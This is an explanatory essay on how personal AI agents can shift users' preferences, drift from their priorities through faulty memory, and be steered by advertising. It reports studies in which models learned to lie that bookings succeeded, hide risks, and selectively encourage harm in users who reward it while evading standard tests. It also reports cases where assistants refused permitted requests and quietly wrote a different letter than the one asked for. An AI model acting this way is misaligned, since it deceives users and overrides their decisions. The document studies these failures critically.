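The long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but the items people chose under it were worth nothing by their original preferences. The penalty fixed this and reduced engagement by about 30%. The improvement isn't surprising, because a system usually improves on the measures its training rewards.

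The researchers also built the incentive into their simulation. Simulated users chose more predictably once they had shifted to certain preferences, which made them easier to engage. The results show that a recommender can exploit this pattern, but not how often it occurs in real people. When the researchers replaced the true user model with one learned from records, the learned model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but it overrated the unpenalised one.

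The choice of baseline is a value judgment. Random suggestions would be an odd baseline for a personal agent. The translator's life without the agent is a more obvious choice, but in that life she replies first to the most insistent client. If a year of this would have made her jumpy and distracted, this baseline would treat jumpiness as safe and penalise an agent that helped her return to deep work. Using her initial preferences instead would penalise every change, including any she had asked for. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method will penalise some harmless ones.

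### Before the change or after?

Carroll and colleagues (2024) address this problem more generally. Most training methods assume that the standard for scoring an agent is fixed, but when the standard is a person's preferences, the agent can influence it.

In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her new one. Suppose it has also learned that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than nagging does. She may end up truly satisfied with a way of eating that would have horrified her at the start.

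The total for the translator's ten weeks of urgent tasks also depends on which of her preferences are used to score them. Counting the suggestions she accepts each week gives 750. By the preferences she had at the start, she would have accepted only 30 a week, for a total of 300, which is worse than the 400 from respecting her deep work. By the preferences she ends up with, she would have accepted 80 every week, even in the first week, which irritated her at the time, for a total of 800.

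Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a serious fault in each:

| Standard | Preferences used to judge the AI at each moment | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has at that moment | Can reward changing the user |
| Final | Those the user ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the user started with | Can lock the user in |
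| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the user develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time | Those of the moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, looking only one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
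| Unanimous ("ParetoUD") | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time standard. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore earn a higher score than it deserves.

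An agent judged by its user's initial preferences gains nothing from changing the standard, but it can still change the user while pursuing something else. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to dislike and keep encouraging him to stay in it.

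The mathematics can't determine which standard is right, because good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. A rise from 40 acceptances to 80 might mean that an agent has made a calm person frantic, or that it has helped someone who dreaded paperwork get on with it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

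### Asking people how they want to change

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) criticises the safe-shifts method for ignoring whether users welcome a change in their preferences. To take this into account, a system needs to know users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that taught him to enjoy them would help him, but the change would count against the recommender if it were judged by his initial preferences.

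People also care how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning or trying new things, and object when somebody else deliberately changes their preferences without permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a system that can predict how a recommendation will change a user's preferences should ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them reject any that are wrong.

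The translator's agent could ask whether she wants to get better at dealing with small tasks quickly, and whether it may use reminders to help her. She might say yes to the first but refuse reminders during deep work. Asking her seems to be the best answer to the problem of baselines, because it lets her decide which changes count as improvements. Carroll and colleagues list the lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation of their model.

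A user's consent requires a decent prediction of how the agent will change her, and the safe-shifts researchers have made such predictions only for simulated users. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then get their consent to the other changes. They think meta-preferences are harder to change, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may affect what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. If that is right, an agent should ask the user about her meta-preferences before it has had much influence on her, and keep a dated record of her answers.

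### Language models trained on simulated feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what language models learn when users' approval is the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The model talked with users simulated by other language models, which then gave it good or bad feedback. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. They wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four settings: therapy-like talk, booking tickets, advice about risky choices, and politics.

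The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool failed and users gave poor feedback when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, and to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The advice setting most resembles the translator's ten weeks, because the reward for influencing the user comes later. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

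In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested what happens when only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the problem.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. For bookings, the filtering stopped the lies but taught the model to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

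The conversations in this study lasted one or two turns, so it isn't evidence about long horizons. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model didn't become clearly more harmful. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. They argue that a small minority of real people plausibly give feedback of this kind, which is all the 2% result requires.

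### Training on the reactions of real people

Later studies used feedback from real people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings that people from around the world had given to chatbot answers in 2023. Two years later, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, compared the new models with others without knowing which was which, and preferred the new ones. On ten-point scales, the new models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a companion rather than a tool). People tended to give higher ratings to answers with either trait.

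Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users, which gives some idea of how far to trust simulations. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in the same order as the real users. But they picked the same favourite as the people they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

The experiment didn't test whether the models changed what people wanted. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed it still reflected their views, although most now used AI far more often. This suggests such views are fairly stable, but people's priorities at work may be less so.

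An agent's flattery doesn't prove that its users' approval caused it, because flattery can also have other causes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. In all nine comparisons, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before any training on preferences between answers. That training raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models never learned from a continuing relationship with a user, so the study doesn't contradict Williams or Kirk.

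Meta has tested this kind of training in a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained two versions, one with a small weight on hearts and one with a larger weight, and compared both with a version trained without hearts, using at least a million real prompts for each.

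The small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the larger one raised it by 28%, from about 1 per 1,000 replies to 1.28. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The model also became more cheerful and started saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and with the larger weight, the model used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes before the user had finished.

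Meta's model had learned to exploit the habits of people who give hearts, which is different from changing what they want. Han and colleagues didn't test whether users' preferences changed. OpenAI also had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve people's well-being, treats this as a sign that training for short-term approval can conflict with users' long-term interests.

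### Agents that keep learning

So far, only simulated recommenders have clearly shifted preferences to earn a long-run reward. Language models have learned to win approval within a conversation or two, and Meta's live test changed how the product behaved but didn't show that users changed. A defender of today's assistants can add that companies mostly don't train them on long-run signals from individual users, so the ten-week incentive never arises.

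Much of this is true. Kirk and colleagues note that commercial systems usually personalise their answers by adding information about the user to the model's instructions, without retraining it. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Long-run rewards are also hard to use. Han and colleagues found heart reactions easy to predict from a model's answers, but warn that it can be much harder to predict a signal such as whether people are still using the product weeks later.

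A model can learn to target particular kinds of users without being trained separately on each user's data. The model that targeted 2% of users had learned from everyone's feedback together, and it identified the kind of user from the conversation. A personal agent with a year of its user's mail would have far more information to use. Kirk and colleagues found that tailoring a model to each person's ratings raised its score by only about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with training on everyone's ratings together.

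Some research systems already learn continually from individuals. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that retrains a personal agent while people use it. Another model uses the user's next message to score the agent's previous reply as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a correction, such as that the agent should have checked a file first, the system also trains the agent on that correction. With three simulated users sharing one model, the agent learned each user's preferred style in about ten sessions on average. But each score depends on the user's next message, so training doesn't reward this agent for changing what a user wants if the benefit comes only weeks later.

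Researchers are training agents over longer horizons. *UserRL* (2025) reports that scoring whole conversations with simulated users trained agents better than finely grading each turn, and *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains agents on complete simulated conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used a fixed set of real conversations, but its researchers expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps updating itself. A conversation is still much shorter than ten weeks. Recommender systems have gone further. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues already described a growing trend towards training them for long-term engagement.

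Other agents learn without any change to the underlying model. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps a record of its user's preferences and revises it after feedback. *HyperHarness* (2026) describes a system that writes a custom program for each user, which runs around an unchanged model. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that memory creates a feedback loop, because each interaction updates the user model, which then guides the agent's next action. In such a loop, the translator could drift towards short tasks, because accepting one would lead the agent to suggest more. Nothing would stop the drift, even though no reward would favour it.

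A company can also introduce a long horizon when it chooses which version to release. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts, along with checks on qualities such as safety and accuracy, to decide whether to release a new model. A company could instead base that decision on months of real use. Suppose it gives two versions of an agent to different groups of users and keeps the one with more accepted suggestions after ten weeks. If one version happens to push small urgent tasks, and its users respond as the translator did, the company will keep that version because it has 750 accepted suggestions to the other's 400. This can happen even if neither version was trained on anything later than the user's next reply.

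## How do an agent's priorities drift away from its user's?

Priority drift is a growing gap between the priorities an agent acts on and those its user now endorses. Training that rewards an agent for changing its user could cause it, but so can ordinary record-keeping. The agent ranks each morning's items partly by its user model, the record it keeps of the user, so errors in that record lead to errors in the ranking. The user may change while the record stays the same. The agent may also distort the record when rewriting it, apply a note to parts of the user's life that the note wasn't about, or trust its own guesses and old conversations over what the user says today.

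### Records that go out of date

Suppose the translator told her agent in January that she was looking for new clients. By April she has more work than she can handle, but she hasn't told the agent, so it still puts every new enquiry near the top of her briefing.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents keep up with users' changing preferences. Its 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Each user makes a series of requests about deliveries, local businesses and travel. Between requests, some preferences appear, disappear or change. The agent must detect these changes from fragments of conversation and records of browsing and orders, many of them irrelevant.

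The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50% of tasks on average when it could reread the user's whole history, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of tasks. When it had to rely on a memory that it maintained itself, its average fell to 45%. The six best-scoring set-ups all did worse with a memory than with the full history, though many weaker models did better with a memory. Scores also tended to fall over the course of a user's series of tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early mistakes in the memory carrying over into later tasks.

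Outdated records explain only some of these failures. Even with a correct list of each user's preferences, the Claude and DeepSeek models averaged only 51% and 53%. The main results don't score changed preferences separately, so they can't show how much those changes contribute to the failures.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 234 scenarios in which people revise facts and decisions over many conversations about research, shopping or personal finance. Each scenario ends with a question that has a right answer and a particular wrong answer that someone would give if they hadn't kept track of the changes. Given the entire conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right answer 15% of the time and the predicted wrong one 64% of the time. The researchers designed the scenarios as traps, so everyday error rates should be much lower. Still,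 the results show that a model can act on outdated information even when its input includes the update.

A model can also overlook a fact that is still true because the user mentions other things far more often. In a case that Fan and colleagues took from an older benchmark, a user with three fish tanks discusses a 20-gallon one at length but mentions only once a one-gallon tank they set up for a friend's child. When the user later asks how many tanks they have, including the one for the friend's child, the model answers two. The translator's agent could make a similar mistake about her sister if she mentions her clients forty times as often.

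Retrieving the right memory doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where a user had replaced one preference with another. With one memory system, a small model called Qwen3-8B had both the old and the new preference available in 99% of cases, but answered correctly in only 24% of those. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, got 73% right overall with the same memory system. Stronger models therefore handle simple replacements like these much better, even if they still fail in Fan's traps.

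### Summaries that exaggerate

An agent that has worked for someone for a year can't reread everything each morning, so it condenses its notes, and later condenses the summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A user says "I like mild spicy food". The agent shortens this to "likes spicy food" in its notes and later changes it to "loves very spicy food", so it suggests ghost pepper wings.

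That example is invented, but Lam and colleagues also explain why the error can grow. If each rewrite adds an error of at most *e*, then *T* rewrites can add up to *T* × *e*. If the agent corrects its notes against the user's original words after every *N* rewrites, the error can't exceed about *N* × *e*, plus whatever the correction misses. Suppose a weekly rewrite can shift a preference by one point on a ten-point scale. After eight weeks the notes could be eight points off, but with a correction every two weeks they could be only about two points off.

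These are upper limits, and errors in different directions would partly cancel out. But there is some reason to expect the errors to go in the same direction. Summaries save space by dropping qualifications such as "mild", "this month" or "if I have time", which usually makes the recorded preference stronger.

Going back to the original words also wouldn't catch changes in the user's circumstances. It would restore "mild" to the note about spicy food, but it wouldn't reveal that the user had since developed a stomach condition.

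Fan and colleagues provide some quantitative evidence that summaries can make a model's answers worse. In one comparison, they had a model write a 250-word summary before it knew the question. Answers based on this summary contained the predicted wrong answer more often than those from any other method in the comparison, and they were less accurate than answers produced without a summary. Similarly, an agent that condenses its notes overnight doesn't know what its user will need the next day.

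### Habits that spread

An accurate note can also do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong part of the user's life. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, using 105 scenarios. In each one, an agent with five or six memories of the user's private life does a professional task by filling in a software tool's settings. The memories reflect one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. The tasks come from seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law.

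In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels. The agent has to merge a large product catalogue and choose between a "quick" and a "comprehensive" check of the data. The user's reading habits are irrelevant to the task but can still lead the agent to choose the quick check.

The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that reflected the trait. They measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the runs without memories. Across eight models, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories of the trait. The problem persisted when three widely used memory systems controlled what was stored and retrieved. These systems often stored a preference as a general instruction, without the context in which the user had expressed it.

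The scenarios were designed to be worst cases. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each one and revised it over four attempts to make another model, GPT-5.2, go wrong as badly as possible. The researchers kept the most effective version after checking that it was realistic and that the memories were irrelevant. The results therefore show how susceptible agents are to this error, but not how often it happens to real users.

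Part of the effect came from memories and settings that shared words, such as a memory about a "quick" read and a setting called "quick". When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios so that the wording no longer matched, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

They also looked for the weakness in real software. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 608 as having settings that a personal trait might affect. The researchers tested 50 of the flagged tools and 50 others, again using memories designed to cause errors, and shifted settings in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In the case closest to a priority-setting agent's work, memories of a thrifty private life led the model to lower a task in the project tracker Linear from high priority to low, even though the task was to deal with the consequences of fraud. All of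 these changes took place in a test environment.

In Llama 3.3, an open model, these memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as a direct order to be thrifty or impatient. When the researchers reversed the shift, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model seems to have treated a fact about someone's private life much like an instruction. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant memories helped only partly. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% for neutral memories.

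In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the 105 scenarios with several memory systems, including the personal agent OpenClaw's, and had an AI judge score the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate rose from 23% without a memory to 77% with OpenClaw's. Llama 3.3's rose from 54% to 66%, so it often chose bad settings even without any information about the user.

Some traits carry over from one part of a person's life to another, so it wouldn't help to keep the parts completely separate. Dabas and colleagues give the example of a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which is relevant to planning their meals because it suggests that they are vegetarian. In 50 harder cases of this kind, a filter meant to remove irrelevant memories kept only 61% of the relevant ones. The translator's thrift on holiday may well extend to her choice of software,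 but probably not to how carefully she wants her contracts checked.

### Guesses about wealth

An agent may also act on things its user never told it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on a user's wealth in this way. Its 32 synthetic users, all named Alex, covered every combination of five two-way traits: rich or in financial trouble, senior or junior at work, healthy or chronically ill, settled or going through upheaval, and living in a rich or a poor neighbourhood. Each Alex wanted a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a PhD programme in computer science. The requests gave no clue to Alex's income; a flight request might mention only a meeting in Chicago. Depending on the test, the agent could look up facts about Alex, read Alex's email or do neither. It then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200.

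The researchers ran about 325,000 of these trials with 13 models. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every type of purchase for which they produced usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. Flights recommended to wealthy users were on average $85 more expensive than those recommended to a user the agent knew nothing about, and flights recommended to poor users were $51 cheaper.

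Hiding the financial facts removed most of the gap, but hiding other facts generally didn't and sometimes widened it. GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew by 40% when it couldn't see the user's employment. Agents could also infer wealth from email alone. Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 after it opened just two emails, compared with $59 when it had access to the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents open the financial emails first, and that the rest of the inbox then weakens the impression those emails give.

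Some of this tailoring may be welcome. A rich traveller who says only that she has a meeting in Chicago may prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a student with little money may be grateful to see fully funded PhD programmes first. The researchers didn't measure whether users would have been better off with different recommendations, and they acknowledge that wealthier people might prefer the more expensive options. But many rich people choose to fly economy. The tailoring is easiest to defend when the user has left the matter open, can see the cheaper options and would accept the agent's reason if told it.

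Recommending a pricier flight to a wealthy user is much harder to defend when she has asked for the cheapest one. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly followed the instruction, with gaps of only about $20. When the user set a price limit in dollars, the gap fell to nearly zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

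Gemini 2.5 Flash gave poor travellers much cheaper flights than wealthy travellers when the request was worded the same way. People may seldom mean "cheapest" literally, and Ellis and Huang's traveller would have ruled out an extremely long layover, but poor travellers dislike long layovers too. If the agent predicts that a wealthy user would pay more for comfort, it can put the cheapest flight first and mention the better one below it.

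The study tested single exchanges without long-term memory, so it doesn't show a gap growing over time. It also used fictional people who were very rich or very poor, and it tested purchases rather than task lists. Still, an agent could make the same kind of inference about the translator. If it concluded from a few overdue bills that she needed money, it might start showing her evening jobs, even though she had asked to keep her evenings free.

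### Past conversations against present instructions

An agent that knows its user well may resist when she changes direction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public accounts of AI systems that drew on earlier conversations, opposed what a user wanted or otherwise mishandled a request. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the requests as procrastination and refused to help. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant kept to the rule, and the programmer was delighted. This assistant was following a rule its user had set, whereas the first had come up with its objection itself.

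These accounts can't show how common the behaviour is, so Yang reproduced it under controlled conditions. Six models each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. In some conversations the executive defended the decision or wavered, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others the executive came to regret it, then asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else.

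The models produced the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of its 45 runs, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier conversation and complied all 130 times, so the conversation caused the resistance. The models also made changes nobody had asked for in 71 of the 197 texts, most often adding an apology or softening the tone.

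In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included an email that faithfully reported the decision. Another 45 withheld the email, and 36 included one announcing a pause or delay instead.

The simulated users gave no reason for suddenly reversing a major decision, so an adviser who questioned the change may have been doing a good job. An email that quietly announces a different decision is much harder to excuse.

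Yang then tested how such behaviour affects people, using 360 participants and an assistant with scripted replies. Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and wrote a letter with the assistant to win over other investors. When the main investor pulled out most of its money, all the participants chose to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. What happened next depended on the group:

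| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for | Finally said they wanted to suspend, not cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 88% | 43% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 47% | 47% | 65% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 61% | 61% | 57% |
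| Openly opposed acting at once | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 87% | 12% | 70% |

When the assistant openly disagreed, many people sent no letter, but those who sent one chose the letter they had asked for. When the assistant switched the letter, almost as many people sent something as when it obeyed, but 75% of the whole group sent the wrong letter. They rated this assistant as no more inclined to question them or change their minds than the obedient one.

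People might read a real letter about their own money more carefully. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves, but they could ask for changes or decide not to send it. All the history in these experiments came from a single conversation or scenario, so Yang's results may not apply to an agent that draws on months of stored memories.

### From a remark to a standing rule

These errors can build on one another. Suppose the translator also helps run a small literary festival whose grant application is due on 27 March. On 2 March she tells her agent, "I'm focusing on fundraising this month."

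| Week | What happens | What the agent's notes contain | A check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent puts emails about the grant first, as she wanted. | "Focusing on fundraising this month (2 March)" | None needed |
| 2 | The agent condenses its notes and loses the time limit. | "Prioritises fundraising" | Comparing the new note with her original words |
| 4 | She submits the application, but the note stays. | "Prioritises fundraising" | Asking, once the deadline has passed, whether the note still applies |
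| 6 | The agent applies the note to her translation work and leaves a publisher's enquiry about a novel out of her briefing. | "Puts fundraising ahead of other work" | Asking whether she meant the festival or all her work |
| 7 | She opens several emails from donors because they are at the top of the briefing. The agent counts this as confirmation. | "Puts fundraising ahead of other work (confirmed)" | Showing her some of what it left out |
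| 8 | She asks for more news from publishers. The agent reminds her that fundraising comes first. | The same | Following the new request and correcting the note |

The user never said anything false, and no single step looks outrageous. The agent was right in the first week, which makes its later mistakes harder to notice. By the seventh week, it was also producing its own evidence, because it had chosen which emails she would see first.

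The error was easiest to prevent in the second week, when the agent only had to keep two words. By the sixth week she couldn't easily have caught it herself, because she didn't know the publisher had written. Adding an expiry date to the original note would have prevented most of the trouble.

### Drift or a change of mind?

The translator's own priorities might have changed. Perhaps she enjoyed raising money for the festival and wants to do more of it. Then the note would be correct by week 7, though the agent reached it by accident. She opens the donors' emails whether or not her priorities have changed, so her behaviour would look much the same.

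Some evidence helps to separate the two. A dated statement of the priority in her own words counts for more than a note the agent has rewritten three times. What she does without the agent's prompting also matters. If she searches for donors' emails herself, or blocks out time in May for another application, that suggests a real change. Opening whatever is at the top of the briefing is much weaker evidence. It also matters whether the original reason for the priority still holds, and here it ended when she submitted the application. None of this is conclusive, because people also change their minds for reasons that don't show up in their email.

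When a user changes their mind after an agent gets involved, the agent may not be the cause. In Yang's experiment, 43% of the people whose assistant simply obeyed still ended up preferring to suspend their investment, compared with 70% of those who got the switched letter. The difference of about 27 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of how many people the switch influenced, but it doesn't show which ones. A personal agent has only one user, so there is no comparison group. A few days with an unranked inbox might be the nearest substitute.

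A user's approval is weaker evidence of what they want than it seems. Of the 45 people who approved and sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but Yang asked them only after they had sent the letter, so some may have come to prefer suspending because they had already acted on it. The translator could also approve every item in her briefing for a month without learning about the novel. To make her approval informative, the agent would have to show her its current note, her original words and a few of the things it had left out.

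A useful check on the model has to bring in something new, such as the user's original words or her answer to a question. Asking the model to double-check itself is no substitute. When Xiang and colleagues added the question "Are you sure?", the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell by between 10 and 28 percentage points on average, depending on how it received its memories. The model was still using the same misleading memories when it reconsidered.

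An agent can also be too quick to assume that something has changed. Fan and colleagues test for this in some scenarios, where an earlier decision still stands even though later events seem to undermine it. Their memory system flags every note that depends on a changed fact, and the flags made it less accurate in the longer scenarios of this type. But an agent that rejected anything contradicting its existing notes could not accept a user's new address. Lam and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to tell drift from a legitimate update.

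The translator asked her agent to keep her evenings free until summer. The agent could drop this rule too early, in March, just because she had accepted a few evening jobs, or keep it too long and still be enforcing it in October.

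## What happens when the agent's maker profits from the user's attention?

An agent can drift from its user's priorities even when nobody profits, but its maker may also have a reason to steer it. If a recruitment site paid the maker to show the translator evening jobs, her briefing would look the same as if the agent had misread its notes about her, and she would have just as much trouble finding the cause.

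### What each source of income rewards

A company can make money from a personal agent through subscriptions, advertising, commissions or data.

Subscriptions come closest to serving the user's interests, because the translator will probably cancel if her agent makes her miss deadlines. Under a flat fee, heavy use also raises the company's computing costs without earning it more. But the company gains if she feels she can't manage without the agent, or if moving a year of stored notes to a rival is too much trouble.

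A company can earn more from advertising when it has people's attention as they are about to spend money and knows what they might buy. An agent that reads its user's mail can give its maker both advantages, since it may learn that the boiler has broken before the user has looked for a plumber. The model of the user that helps the agent rank their tasks for the morning can also help choose which ads to show them.

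A company that earns its money from commissions needs the user to buy something, whether or not the purchase suits them. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents, explains why the usual business tests don't show whether a purchase suits the traveller. Companies compare two versions of a message by counting how many travellers book, and a message that pushes an unsuitable hotel with a high commission can raise bookings as much as one that recommends a better match.

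*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate, balanced answer can still steer people towards what an advertiser wants them to do. If an accounting-software company paid for the translator's agent to mention her unpaid invoices more often, every reminder would be true, but her sister would move further down the list.

### Advertising at OpenAI and Meta in late 2026

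OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries by 21 October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the ad business was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The higher figure is a full-year projection from an unusually busy shopping period.

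ChatGPT shows ads on its Free plan and low-cost Go plan. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, OpenAI promises that it labels ads, runs them on separate systems from the chat model and doesn't let advertisers alter ChatGPT's answers or see people's chats. It also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If users leave personalisation on, however, the ad system can use their past chats and stored memories. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

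In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised in February to show the most relevant ad first when several advertisers matched a conversation. Its help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model uses several messages to work out what the user wants and also runs the auction. Auctions are a normal way to sell ads, but the change shows how quickly a company can revise such rules.

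OpenAI keeps the individual and business plans that include Dots free of ads, so someone with a Dot shouldn't see ads in ChatGPT. The promise that advertisers can't influence answers presumably also covers a Dot's suggestions, but the help page doesn't mention Dots. Clarifying this would be useful because a Dot that proposes two dinner deliveries has chosen two businesses before its user asks for anything.

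Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Since 16 December 2025, its privacy policy has allowed it to use people's interactions with its AI services to personalise ads, as Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* and Visualping's *Meta Publishes Upcoming Update to Privacy Policy* (2025) describe. Meta already used data from outside businesses, such as people's purchases, for ads. In June 2026 it began using this data to personalise its AI's answers too, and it has removed a setting that let people disconnect the data from their accounts, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses*.

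Muse is free for basic use, but Techlicious reports that Meta plans to charge for extra capabilities. Under Meta's general terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, users of the covered products agree to see personalised ads and sponsored content instead of paying. It is unclear from that clause whether Meta can use a mailbox connected to Muse to choose ads, or whether a business can pay to appear among Muse's suggestions. These questions matter more for Muse than for Dots because Muse is aimed at people who don't want to pay.

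### What models do when a sponsor is involved

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as booking assistants for a company that earned commissions from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged each model to favour these airlines but left the decision to the model. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights to a user, and the one from a commission-paying airline cost nearly twice as much.

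Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models gave the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Priyanshu and colleagues found a similar difference when there was no sponsor.

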